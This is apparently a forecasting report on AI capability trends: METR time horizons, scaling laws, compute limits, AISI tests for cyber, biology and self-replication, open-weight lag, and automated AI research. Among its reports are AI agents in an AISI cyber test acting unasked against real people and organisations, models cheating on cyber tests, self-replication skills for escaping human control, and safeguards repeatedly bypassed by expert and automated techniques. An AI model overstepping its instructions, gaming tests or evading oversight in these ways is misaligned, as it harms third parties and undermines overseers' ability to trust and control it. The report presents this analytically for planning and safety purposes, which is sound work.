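The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) figures of 4 minutes for March 2024 and 12 hours for February 2026 imply a doubling time of about three months. METR's doubling time is seven months, but the two can both be right because they cover different periods. METR's figure is an average over six years, most of them before growth accelerated, whereas the GO-Science figures begin at about the time it accelerated.

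GO-Science's starting date also comes at the end of a flat stretch. METR estimates that the original GPT-4 already had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, a year earlier. Counting from then, the time horizon doubled 7.7 times in 35 months, or once every 4.6 months. Starting a year earlier lengthens the doubling time by half because the time horizon was nearly the same at both dates.

The other endpoint is just as uncertain. METR's interval for the 12-hour measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. With GO-Science's starting point, the doubling time is 3.6 months using the lower figure and 2.3 months using the upper one. METR fits a line to all the models in a period because the result is less sensitive to any one model.

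The early part of the rise may also exaggerate the gain in ability. The increase from 4 to 30 minutes accounts for 2.9 of the 7.5 doublings between GO-Science's two dates, so nearly two-fifths of the measured growth took place in a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changed.

Fitting a line to all the data still leaves long projections uncertain. For models since 2023, METR's uncertainty interval for the doubling time ran from 107 to 161 days. Even if the trend continues unchanged, projections from the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of 2.2 after one year and about 53 after five.

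### Why trends break

A new training method can change the pace of capability gains. A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o only 127. Reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, explains much of that difference, so a projection based on pretraining loss alone would have missed it.

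The trend in pretraining loss also broke in 2026. OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. A straight line had fitted the losses well for more than three years before the change.

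Whether the new pace will last depends on what caused it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and could apply computing power it had previously been unable to use well. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described the model it was developing around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, part of the fall in loss is a one-time catch-up, and projecting the slope since February would greatly overestimate future progress. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but treats it as the default explanation.

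Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss figures departed from their trend while two broad capability indices did not. METR staff hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use additional output, the text a model produces while working on a problem, and that this could explain the discrepancy. For a planner, the disagreement means that a break in one measure is weak evidence of a break in what AI can do.

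Trends can also slow when developers run short of something they need. When reinforcement learning used a small share of a developer's computing power, the developer could increase it tenfold without a much larger budget. Once it takes a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) looks at how much computing power matters by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose developers used nearly the same training methods for every size. Time horizons rose with training compute approximately as a power law:

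H = A × C^β

C is compute, and A and β are constants. If training methods stay the same and compute doubles half as often, the time horizon doubles half as often too. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. The evidence is rough, because the researchers estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does.

Finally, a trend can break because the measure stops working, as METR's old task set did above 16 hours. Replacing the tasks can also change the slope, so a jump or plateau that coincides with a new task set may be caused by the tasks rather than by a change in AI progress.

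### The shape of the curve

All these projections assume exponential growth. METR tested this assumption on models released from early 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity by a fixed date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that similar extrapolations have worked reasonably well in related fields, such as Moore's law for computer chips. However, the case for one constant rate since 2019 has weakened, because a single exponential fitted slightly less well when METR re-measured the models in January 2026.

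Those who expect faster-than-exponential growth think each doubling will take less time than the last. One reason is that AI increasingly helps with AI research, and the doubled pace of progress that METR found at Anthropic may be an example. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Another reason follows from Cotra's argument about long projects. If a system that can do two-week tasks needs few new skills to do six-month ones, its time horizon could rise sharply with only a small gain in ability.

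If the next doubling of the time horizon takes 3.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 35 months (3.5/0.1). The time horizon would then become infinite in November 2029, meaning that AI could complete at least half of tasks like those METR tests, however long they took a person. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, the date moves to October 2032, beyond the five-year period. METR's measurements are far too noisy to distinguish 5% from 10%, or either from zero.

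Growth accelerated in 2024, but this may have been a single step. In a long-running forum thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) compared developers' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company's progress was nearly linear before and after its step. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic's acceleration came from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had done earlier, rather than from AI agents speeding up its research.

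The latest time horizons fit this account better than continual acceleration. Faisal gives METR's current doubling time as about 110 days. In January it was 89 days for models released since 2024. The two figures come from different tasks, so they don't show a slowdown, but there is no sign of the doubling time getting shorter during 2026.

Growth could also level off, as it does on a logistic, or S-shaped, curve:

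H(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t−m)))

K is the ceiling, r the initial growth rate and m the date at which the time horizon reaches half the ceiling. Long before m, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the formula is almost exactly exponential. The data are then enough to estimate r but not K, because a low ceiling reached soon and a high ceiling reached later produce nearly the same early curve. METR doesn't fit a logistic curve because small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling, and because it had seen no sign of slowing. The lack of a slowdown so far is therefore weak evidence about when one might come. Forecasters who expect a slowdown have to argue from its causes, such as limits on computing power.

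An exponential whose rate occasionally changes fits the record best. The growth rate rose substantially in 2024 and stayed higher, and neither the seven-month trend nor *AI 2027*'s faster curve included a one-time increase like this.

### One, two and five years ahead

A projection from measured trends is worth using for December 2027. By then, a 40-hour time horizon would grow to 80 hours if it doubled every 12 months, or to 431 hours if it doubled every 3.5 months. The best systems will probably complete software tasks of two weeks to two and a half months about half the time, if a program can check the result. If the 80% time horizon remains about ten times shorter, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, they will complete tasks of one to five working days about 80% of the time. Past projections over about a year have been wrong by factors of two to five, in both directions, so a result somewhat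 outside these ranges would not be very surprising.

By December 2028, the same doubling times give a range from 160 hours to about 4,600, or from one working month to more than two working years. The lower end is more useful for planning because it assumes a slower pace than METR has measured over any period of several years, and AI would still be close to doing month-long software tasks half the time. A safety measure that takes two years to build should be designed for systems at least that capable. The upper end is much less certain because two years is long enough for developers to adopt a new training method or run short of computing power.

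Extrapolation gives no useful central estimate for the end of 2031. METR's record covers about seven years and includes at least one lasting change of pace, so a five-year projection at a constant rate assumes more stability than the record shows. Starting from a task length of 40 hours, the slowest of the three rates leads to tasks of about eight working months, and the fastest leads to tasks that would take more years than anyone could set. Even the slowest projection assumes that progress continues. The only firm minimum is what AI can already do, since the systems that complete week-long tasks today will still exist in 2031.

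## Government tests of dangerous capabilities

AISI tests AI systems for dangerous skills, such as those needed to help someone make a biological weapon or take over a company's network. Officials can't judge these dangers from METR's time horizons or general benchmarks. AISI tested more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. The table gives the main scores from its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which doesn't name models or developers. Each score is for the best model at the time.

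| Test | Human comparison | First result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | People with one to three years' experience | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Length of cyber task completed half the time | Cyber experts' times, mostly estimated | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
| Open-ended biology questions | PhD-level biologists, who scored 38% | 40% below the experts (2022) | 60% above the experts |
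| Software tasks of an hour or more | Experts' estimated times | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | None | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |

Of these measures, only task length can keep doubling. Percentage scores stop at 100, which also limits comparisons with experts. Because the biologists scored 38%, no model can score more than about 163% higher than they did. These tests can therefore saturate, as METR's did.

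### Cyber security

In AISI's narrow cyber tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need, from technical work outside security to more than ten years as a security expert. In 2025 it tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task.

AISI uses METR's method to measure task length. Human experts have timed over a third of the tasks, and AISI uses expert estimates for the rest. In the *Trends Report*, the length of task that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI described this figure as an upper bound, so the true doubling time might be shorter. AISI's estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, according to its May 2026 publication *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The choice of period may account for part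 of the change, because the newer estimate starts in late 2024, when developers introduced models trained to reason at length. No single model was responsible for the result, since leaving out any one of them gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts, found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

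Two models released in spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above AISI's trend, but nobody knows by how much. Only six of the narrow tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

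AISI's harder tests are cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to take over step by step. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. When AISI wrote the *Trends Report*, models still did poorly on ranges. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, and a later version succeeded in six out of ten attempts.

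AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

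AISI has too few ranges to calculate a doubling time. But only eight months passed between the first success on The Last Ones and the announcement that two models had beaten a much better defended network in every attempt. The test's designers, who had more information than almost anyone outside the companies, did not expect this.

### Chemistry and biology

For chemistry and biology, AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored an average of only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biologists at the beginning of 2024. By 2025 the best model scored 60% higher than the biologists, which implies a score of about 61%, and models' performance in chemistry was catching up quickly.

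AISI also tested whether models could help with practical work. In mid-2024 a model first outperformed experts at diagnosing what had gone wrong in an experiment. By late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested outperformed the experts, and the best scored almost 90% higher. From mid-2025 models also outperformed experts on questions that included photographs like those a confused beginner might take.

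AISI also tested whether models could write protocols, the written instructions for an experiment. It scored the protocols from 1 to 10, where anything below 5 lacked an essential component, and had some of them tried in a laboratory to check the scores. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024. Non-experts who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for one difficult procedure, compared with those who used only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9, presumably at the usual 95% level). The ratio of success rates would be smaller than the ratio of odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group did.

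In late 2025, models still failed at some longer tasks. They could find the information needed for a biological design task but struggled to assemble it correctly from start to finish. The *Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025, and AI agents have become much better at long tasks since then, so this weakness may not have lasted.

### Autonomous behaviour

AISI tests for skills that an AI system would need to escape human control. The main one is self-replication, in which a system copies itself onto other computers. AISI's RepliBench breaks this into smaller tasks, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on the 11 tasks that AISI tracked over time, and two models exceeded 60% in summer 2025.

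To replicate itself, a model would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing, and the test tasks are simplified versions of the real ones, so a score of 60% does not mean that it could succeed six times in ten. Models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on other computers and staying there. AISI concluded in 2025 that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in the real world, and it had seen none try without being told to.

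Evidence on a separate question, whether models will overstep their instructions, became more worrying in 2026. During a routine cyber test, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people and organisations, which nobody had asked them to do. AISI disclosed the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most testing around the end of September, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. The incident is a warning about the models and also a practical problem for planners who rely on government tests, because AISI may have to stop testing for safety reasons more often as systems become more dangerous.

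### The effort needed to defeat safeguards

Safeguards are the measures developers use to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. AISI's experts have found a way past them in every system they have tested, but doing so has become harder in some cases. Getting answers to prohibited biology questions took an expert 10 minutes with one leading system and more than 7 hours with another released six months later.

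Two systems are not enough to establish a trend, and AISI chose this example from biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. Simple attacks succeeded against some other recent systems. Safeguards also do not improve automatically as models become more capable. Across the models AISI compared, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them, so extending the 40-fold improvement into 2027 would mean guessing how much effort companies will make.

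Hours of expert effort may also be a poor measure from now on, because attackers who can automate the work need fewer experts. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that works against the best-defended systems.

### What a planner can infer from past scores

AISI wrote that its *Trends Report* "should not be read as a forecast". The scores describe existing models, and AISI attached no probabilities to what future models will do. Officials can still use the report to inform policy decisions, as the UK government's factsheet says they will.

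A planner who used the eight-month doubling time as a forecast would have expected the length of cyber tasks AI can complete to grow 2.8-fold in a year. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it grows 5.9-fold.

The scores are more useful as a minimum, and probably a low one. AISI thinks it generally underestimates what models can do, because it often can't retrain them for a task and doesn't give them unlimited computing power. In one experiment, its staff raised a model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points by spending two weeks improving the model's tools and instructions. A success is therefore much stronger evidence than a failure, provided the model didn't cheat. Successes need to be checked for this, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

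### From a test to real harm

GPT-6.2 Astra's success at Zero Energy doesn't mean that an OpenAI customer could use it to break into a well-run company. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Thesis9 points out that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its tests, which should make future results more informative. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

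An October 2026 study of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, provides some evidence from real software. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the researchers found that the model could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. This is close to real harm, although researchers rather than criminals produced the attacks.

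The same month brought so many disclosures of critical vulnerabilities that some people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but he is more cautious about how much damage has followed. He sees the strain on incident responders as a sign that the system is working, and he considers thefts from cryptocurrency firms a poor indicator because criminals were robbing them long before AI could help.

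In biology, test results are probably a weaker guide to real harm, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as correct answers. In AISI's laboratory studies, novices with access to a language model completed some difficult practical tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But the most determined participants may have used it more, so this correlation doesn't prove that the model helped them succeed.

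Sometimes a capability grows but the expected harm doesn't appear. AISI found that larger models are better at changing people's minds about politics. But in its experiment on political research, people who used AI ended up as well informed as people who searched the internet. AISI notes that other studies have reached different conclusions.

### How long a capability stays in a few hands

The companies that make the best closed models can monitor users, ban them and withdraw a model. None of this is possible with an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Users can also remove its safeguards. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones therefore determines how long companies keep some control over a dangerous capability.

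The spring 2026 jump in cyber capability has provided a real example. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April so that defenders could use it first. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an interest in the comparison, but other estimates of the lag are close to theirs:

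| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and ranges | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | About 3 months |

AISI's range for how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones comes from two kinds of test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that on narrow tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, but on long cyber ranges it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In July, AISI could not say whether open-weight models would repeat the spring jump, but they did, and the lag stayed about the same. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos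 5* (2026) reports that a model whose weights became public in November performed about as well on three new cyber ranges as a leading closed model from June.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on an index built from cyber benchmarks. The general estimate of about three months comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which found that a publicly available closed model had first matched the overall score of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days before 3 December.

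Much of the difference comes from which capability is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro appears in both Raschka's and AISI's latest results, and when its weights were released it was 64 days behind on general capability but four to five months behind on cyber ranges. AISI suggested in 2025 that open-weight models might struggle more with long tasks, or that their developers might concentrate on well-known benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, provides some support for the second idea. It found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't prepare for.

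Raschka's two figures for the same model measure different things. For 64 days, only closed models had that level of capability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model trailed by 93 days, and that lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Anyone estimating warning time needs the 64-day figure. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Since AISI sometimes tests models before release, the government may get more warning than the public does.

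An official may want to know when criminals will be able to download a model that can beat Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra could do so by 28 September 2026, at least with its safeguards off, if AISI's range test used the same version as the other results AISI published that day. AISI's lag of four to seven months for open-weight models puts an equivalent one between late January and late April 2027. AISI announced the range result on 1 December, so an organisation that first learned of the danger then would have two to five months to prepare.

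Raschka's figure of 64 days would have put the date at 1 December itself, leaving no warning. But Kimi K3.1 Pro did not complete AISI's hardest range, so the cyber estimates seem to be the better guide for this purpose.

The few months between a closed model gaining a dangerous capability and open-weight models matching it are enough time to install overdue security updates, but not to build an institution. AISI had a 25-month lead time. For a similar body to be ready when open-weight models gain the capability, the government would need to start 18 to 21 months before any closed model has it, when there is no test result to act on.

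## Forecasts built from computing power and automated AI research

A government that starts building a safety measure before any model has the capability the measure guards against can't simply extend the current trend, because the pace of progress may change in the meantime. Some forecasters try to anticipate such changes by estimating how much computing power, money and research go into AI, how fast these inputs will grow, and how much capability they produce. Progress could slow before the end of 2031 if developers can no longer multiply their computing power every year, or speed up if AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI.

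### What more compute buys

A scaling law is a formula for the pretraining loss, or error in predicting text, that a training run of a given size will produce. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted this one:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens of training text. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. The compute needed for training is roughly proportional to N times D.

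DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for those values. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, would need about 100 times the compute and have a loss of 1.81. This would halve the avoidable part of the loss, which is everything above 1.69. Returns on compute diminish steeply but predictably, so developers can estimate the loss of an expensive model before they train it.

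Abilities are much harder to predict than loss. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of it routine, while the ability to break into a computer may depend on a few rare pieces of knowledge. On long tasks, a steady fall in errors can also take a model from almost always failing to usually succeeding. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the task less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step it will succeed 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it will succeed 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning after pretraining further weakens the link between loss and ability, as it did from GPT-4o to o3.

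### How fast the inputs have grown

The compute used to train frontier models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Spending has grown more slowly because newer chips do more work for the same money. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training costs have grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

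Researchers also find ways to get the same result with less compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, estimates that this algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year. Forecasters multiply growth in training compute by growth in efficiency to get the growth in what they call effective compute. If training compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 14-fold.

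A slowdown in compute growth makes a large difference over five years. If compute quadruples every year, it is 1,024 times as large after five years (4^5). If it only doubles every year, it is 32 times as large (2^5).

### Power, chips, data and money

Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each physical constraint would allow in 2030, in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024). The table converts its results into multiples of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4:

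| Constraint | Expected supply in 2030 | Largest training run, compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts, spread across US data centres | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 5,000 to 250,000 times |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 3,000 to 10 million times |

In 2024, Epoch AI concluded that a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power was the tightest constraint. If training compute grows fourfold a year, developers would reach that size in late 2029, six and a half years after GPT-4's release. These estimates suggest that growth could continue at this rate for most of the decade but might not continue in 2031. Their ranges are so wide that power could become a constraint two years earlier or later than estimated.

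Developers may run short of money before they run short of electricity. If the cost of a training run keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, a run that costs $1 billion today would be followed in five years by one costing $80 billion. In *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025), Epoch AI expected AI investment to reach hundreds of billions of dollars if the trend continued. Developers can raise that much only while investors expect a return.

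AI shares fell in autumn 2026, which suggests that investors had become more doubtful. Lower share prices make new data centres harder to finance but don't affect those already running. Because data centres take a long time to build, any effect on training runs would probably appear from 2028 onwards. A fall in share prices over one autumn is also weak evidence about a five-year investment programme.

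Other forecasters had expected a slowdown at about that time for different reasons. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) predicted that compute growth would probably begin to slow in about four years, around 2029. OpenAI's spending forecasts, made before the share fall, imply slower growth from about 2028.

### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

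Whitfill and his co-authors used those OpenAI forecasts to estimate how slower growth in compute would affect the trend in time horizons. In their model, developers use compute both to train new systems and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. When compute grows more slowly, both sources of progress slow down. The growth rate of time horizons is therefore proportional to that of compute, so if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, time horizons would take twice as long to double.

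Under OpenAI's forecasts, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. It would reach 80% seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

The supporting evidence is a comparison of large and small models in the Llama and Qwen families, in which the largest models fell below the expected line. The co-authors suggest this happened because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. Correcting for this raised the share of the variation that the line explains from 91% to 95%. They don't consider the result decisive because it covers only two families.

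The paper's date of 2033 for month-long tasks already looks much too late. If the best systems can complete week-long tasks today, month-long ones are only two doublings away, and each doubling would have to take about three years for that date to be right. The paper assumed a starting trend of one doubling every seven months, before it was clear how much faster progress had become. Its rule for converting a compute slowdown into a time-horizon slowdown could still be right.

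The rule gives a more useful range when applied to today's systems. Suppose time horizons start at 40 hours and double every seven months until the end of 2028, when compute growth halves and the doubling time becomes 14 months. By December 2031 they would have doubled six times and reached 2,560 hours, or about 1.3 working years. Without the slowdown they would reach about 7.6 working years. A planner would have to prepare for very capable systems in either case.

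### When AI supplies the research effort

This model assumes that compute for experiments, not the number or skill of researchers, limits the search for better algorithms. If that is wrong, AI systems that do research could speed up their own improvement. Forecasters usually describe the process with an equation that economists developed for the growth of ideas:

(dA/dt)/A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the quality of AI software, measured so that when A doubles, developers need half as much compute for the same result. The left side is the growth rate of A. R is research effort, and λ determines how much extra effort speeds up progress. When λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the pace, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work. β determines how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the software improves, and θ is a constant.

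With a fixed number of human researchers, R stays the same while A rises, so progress slows. Companies have kept up the pace by hiring more people and buying more compute for experiments. If AI does the research, R grows with A. Setting R equal to A gives a growth rate of θ × A^(λ−β), which rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller.

Suppose λ is 1, and software starts by doubling in quality every 6.6 months, the pace implied by 3.5-fold growth a year. The five-year result depends on β:

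| β | λ/β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Software quality after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 15% longer | 71 times better |
| 1 | 1 | Same length | 525 times better |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 13% shorter | Infinite after 51 months |

Nothing improves infinitely, so the equation must stop working before the 51 months are up. But it shows how much the forecast depends on whether λ/β is above or below 1.

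Published estimates of the ratio fall on both sides of 1. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found a ratio of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose development is unusually well documented. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 for AI, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

The growth rates in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* allow another rough estimate of λ/β. When research effort grows steadily, the growth rate of software quality settles at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. If compute is the measure of effort, 3.5-fold growth in efficiency and four- to sixfold growth in compute give a ratio between 0.7 and 0.9. But OpenAI's total research compute grew about 3.3-fold a year, nearly the same rate as its time horizons, and using that figure gives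 a ratio of 1.05. A modest disagreement about past compute growth is therefore enough to move the ratio from below 1 to above 1 and reverse the conclusion.

### Experiments need compute

An AI researcher that thinks a hundred times faster than a person still has to wait for its experiments to finish. The equation can allow for this by dividing research effort into labour, L, and compute for experiments, E:

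R = L^α × E^(1−α)

Here α is the weight of labour. If AI increases L but E stays fixed, progress accelerates only if α × λ is greater than β. With equal weights for labour and compute, λ/β would have to exceed 2. The rough estimates of 0.7 to 1.05, which treat research effort as a single input, are well below 2.

AI could still speed up research considerably without causing runaway growth, because compute for experiments is also growing. If λ/β is 1 and the weights are equal, software would eventually improve twice as fast with AI researchers as with a fixed number of human ones. It would keep improving at that pace for as long as compute kept growing at the same rate. This would look like the single lasting change of pace in the time-horizon record, rather than a curve that keeps getting steeper.

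Supporters of the *AI 2027* scenario reply that better researchers would waste less compute. According to *ai 2027*, a wiki page that reproduces a summary of the argument, better algorithms account for about half of AI progress since 2020. If algorithms improved ten times as fast and compute stayed constant, overall progress would be five times as fast. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the tenfold speedup, which is what the objection disputes. Choosing experiments better would help, but no company has yet had automated researchers good enough to test how far better choices can replace running more experiments.

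### How much research AI does at OpenAI

The best public data on research automation come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, which estimates how often coding agents complete real research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
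|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

On tasks from the company's own work, the agents did better in October on four- to eight-hour tasks than they had in March on two- to four-hour tasks. The length of task they could complete at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is faster than METR's original benchmark trend.

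The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the heaviest users run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs, and that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

The 46% covers only tasks of a certain length that staff chose to give to agents, so it isn't the share of all research that AI now does. Staff presumably kept much of the work they expected agents to do badly. Even if agents could do 46% of all research instantly, people would still have to do the other 54% at their old pace, so research would be only 1/0.54, or about 1.85, times as fast. For research to be ten times as fast, agents would have to do 90% of it instantly.

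The work that remains may be the hardest to automate. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. METR found that none of the AI-designed tests were useful, which also suggests that the remaining work will be hard to automate.

An agent can save time even when it needs human help to finish a task. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, reported that in earlier OpenAI data, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. A researcher who spends 20 minutes helping an agent finish a six-hour task still saves more than five hours. Success rates without human help therefore understate how useful the agents are, although they also leave out the time people lose on tasks that fail.

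More completed tasks don't necessarily mean faster progress. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. But they also had more compute, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from agents, as The Rundown AI points out. OpenAI's success charts also exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes, which makes the success rates hard to generalise.

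It is unclear from the benchmarks how capable the agents are at ordinary research. Naam compared the same models on benchmarks and on AI companies' internal tasks. At 80% success, the time horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons on METR's tasks and on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies differ by only a factor of two or three. It also found that when results were cheap and easy to check, models' 50% time horizons were about 20 times those on METR's tasks, whereas its author had expected a factor of four. Automation is therefore likely to be very uneven, with AI completing very large programming projects while people still decide which experiments to run.

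### Measuring the speed of research at Anthropic

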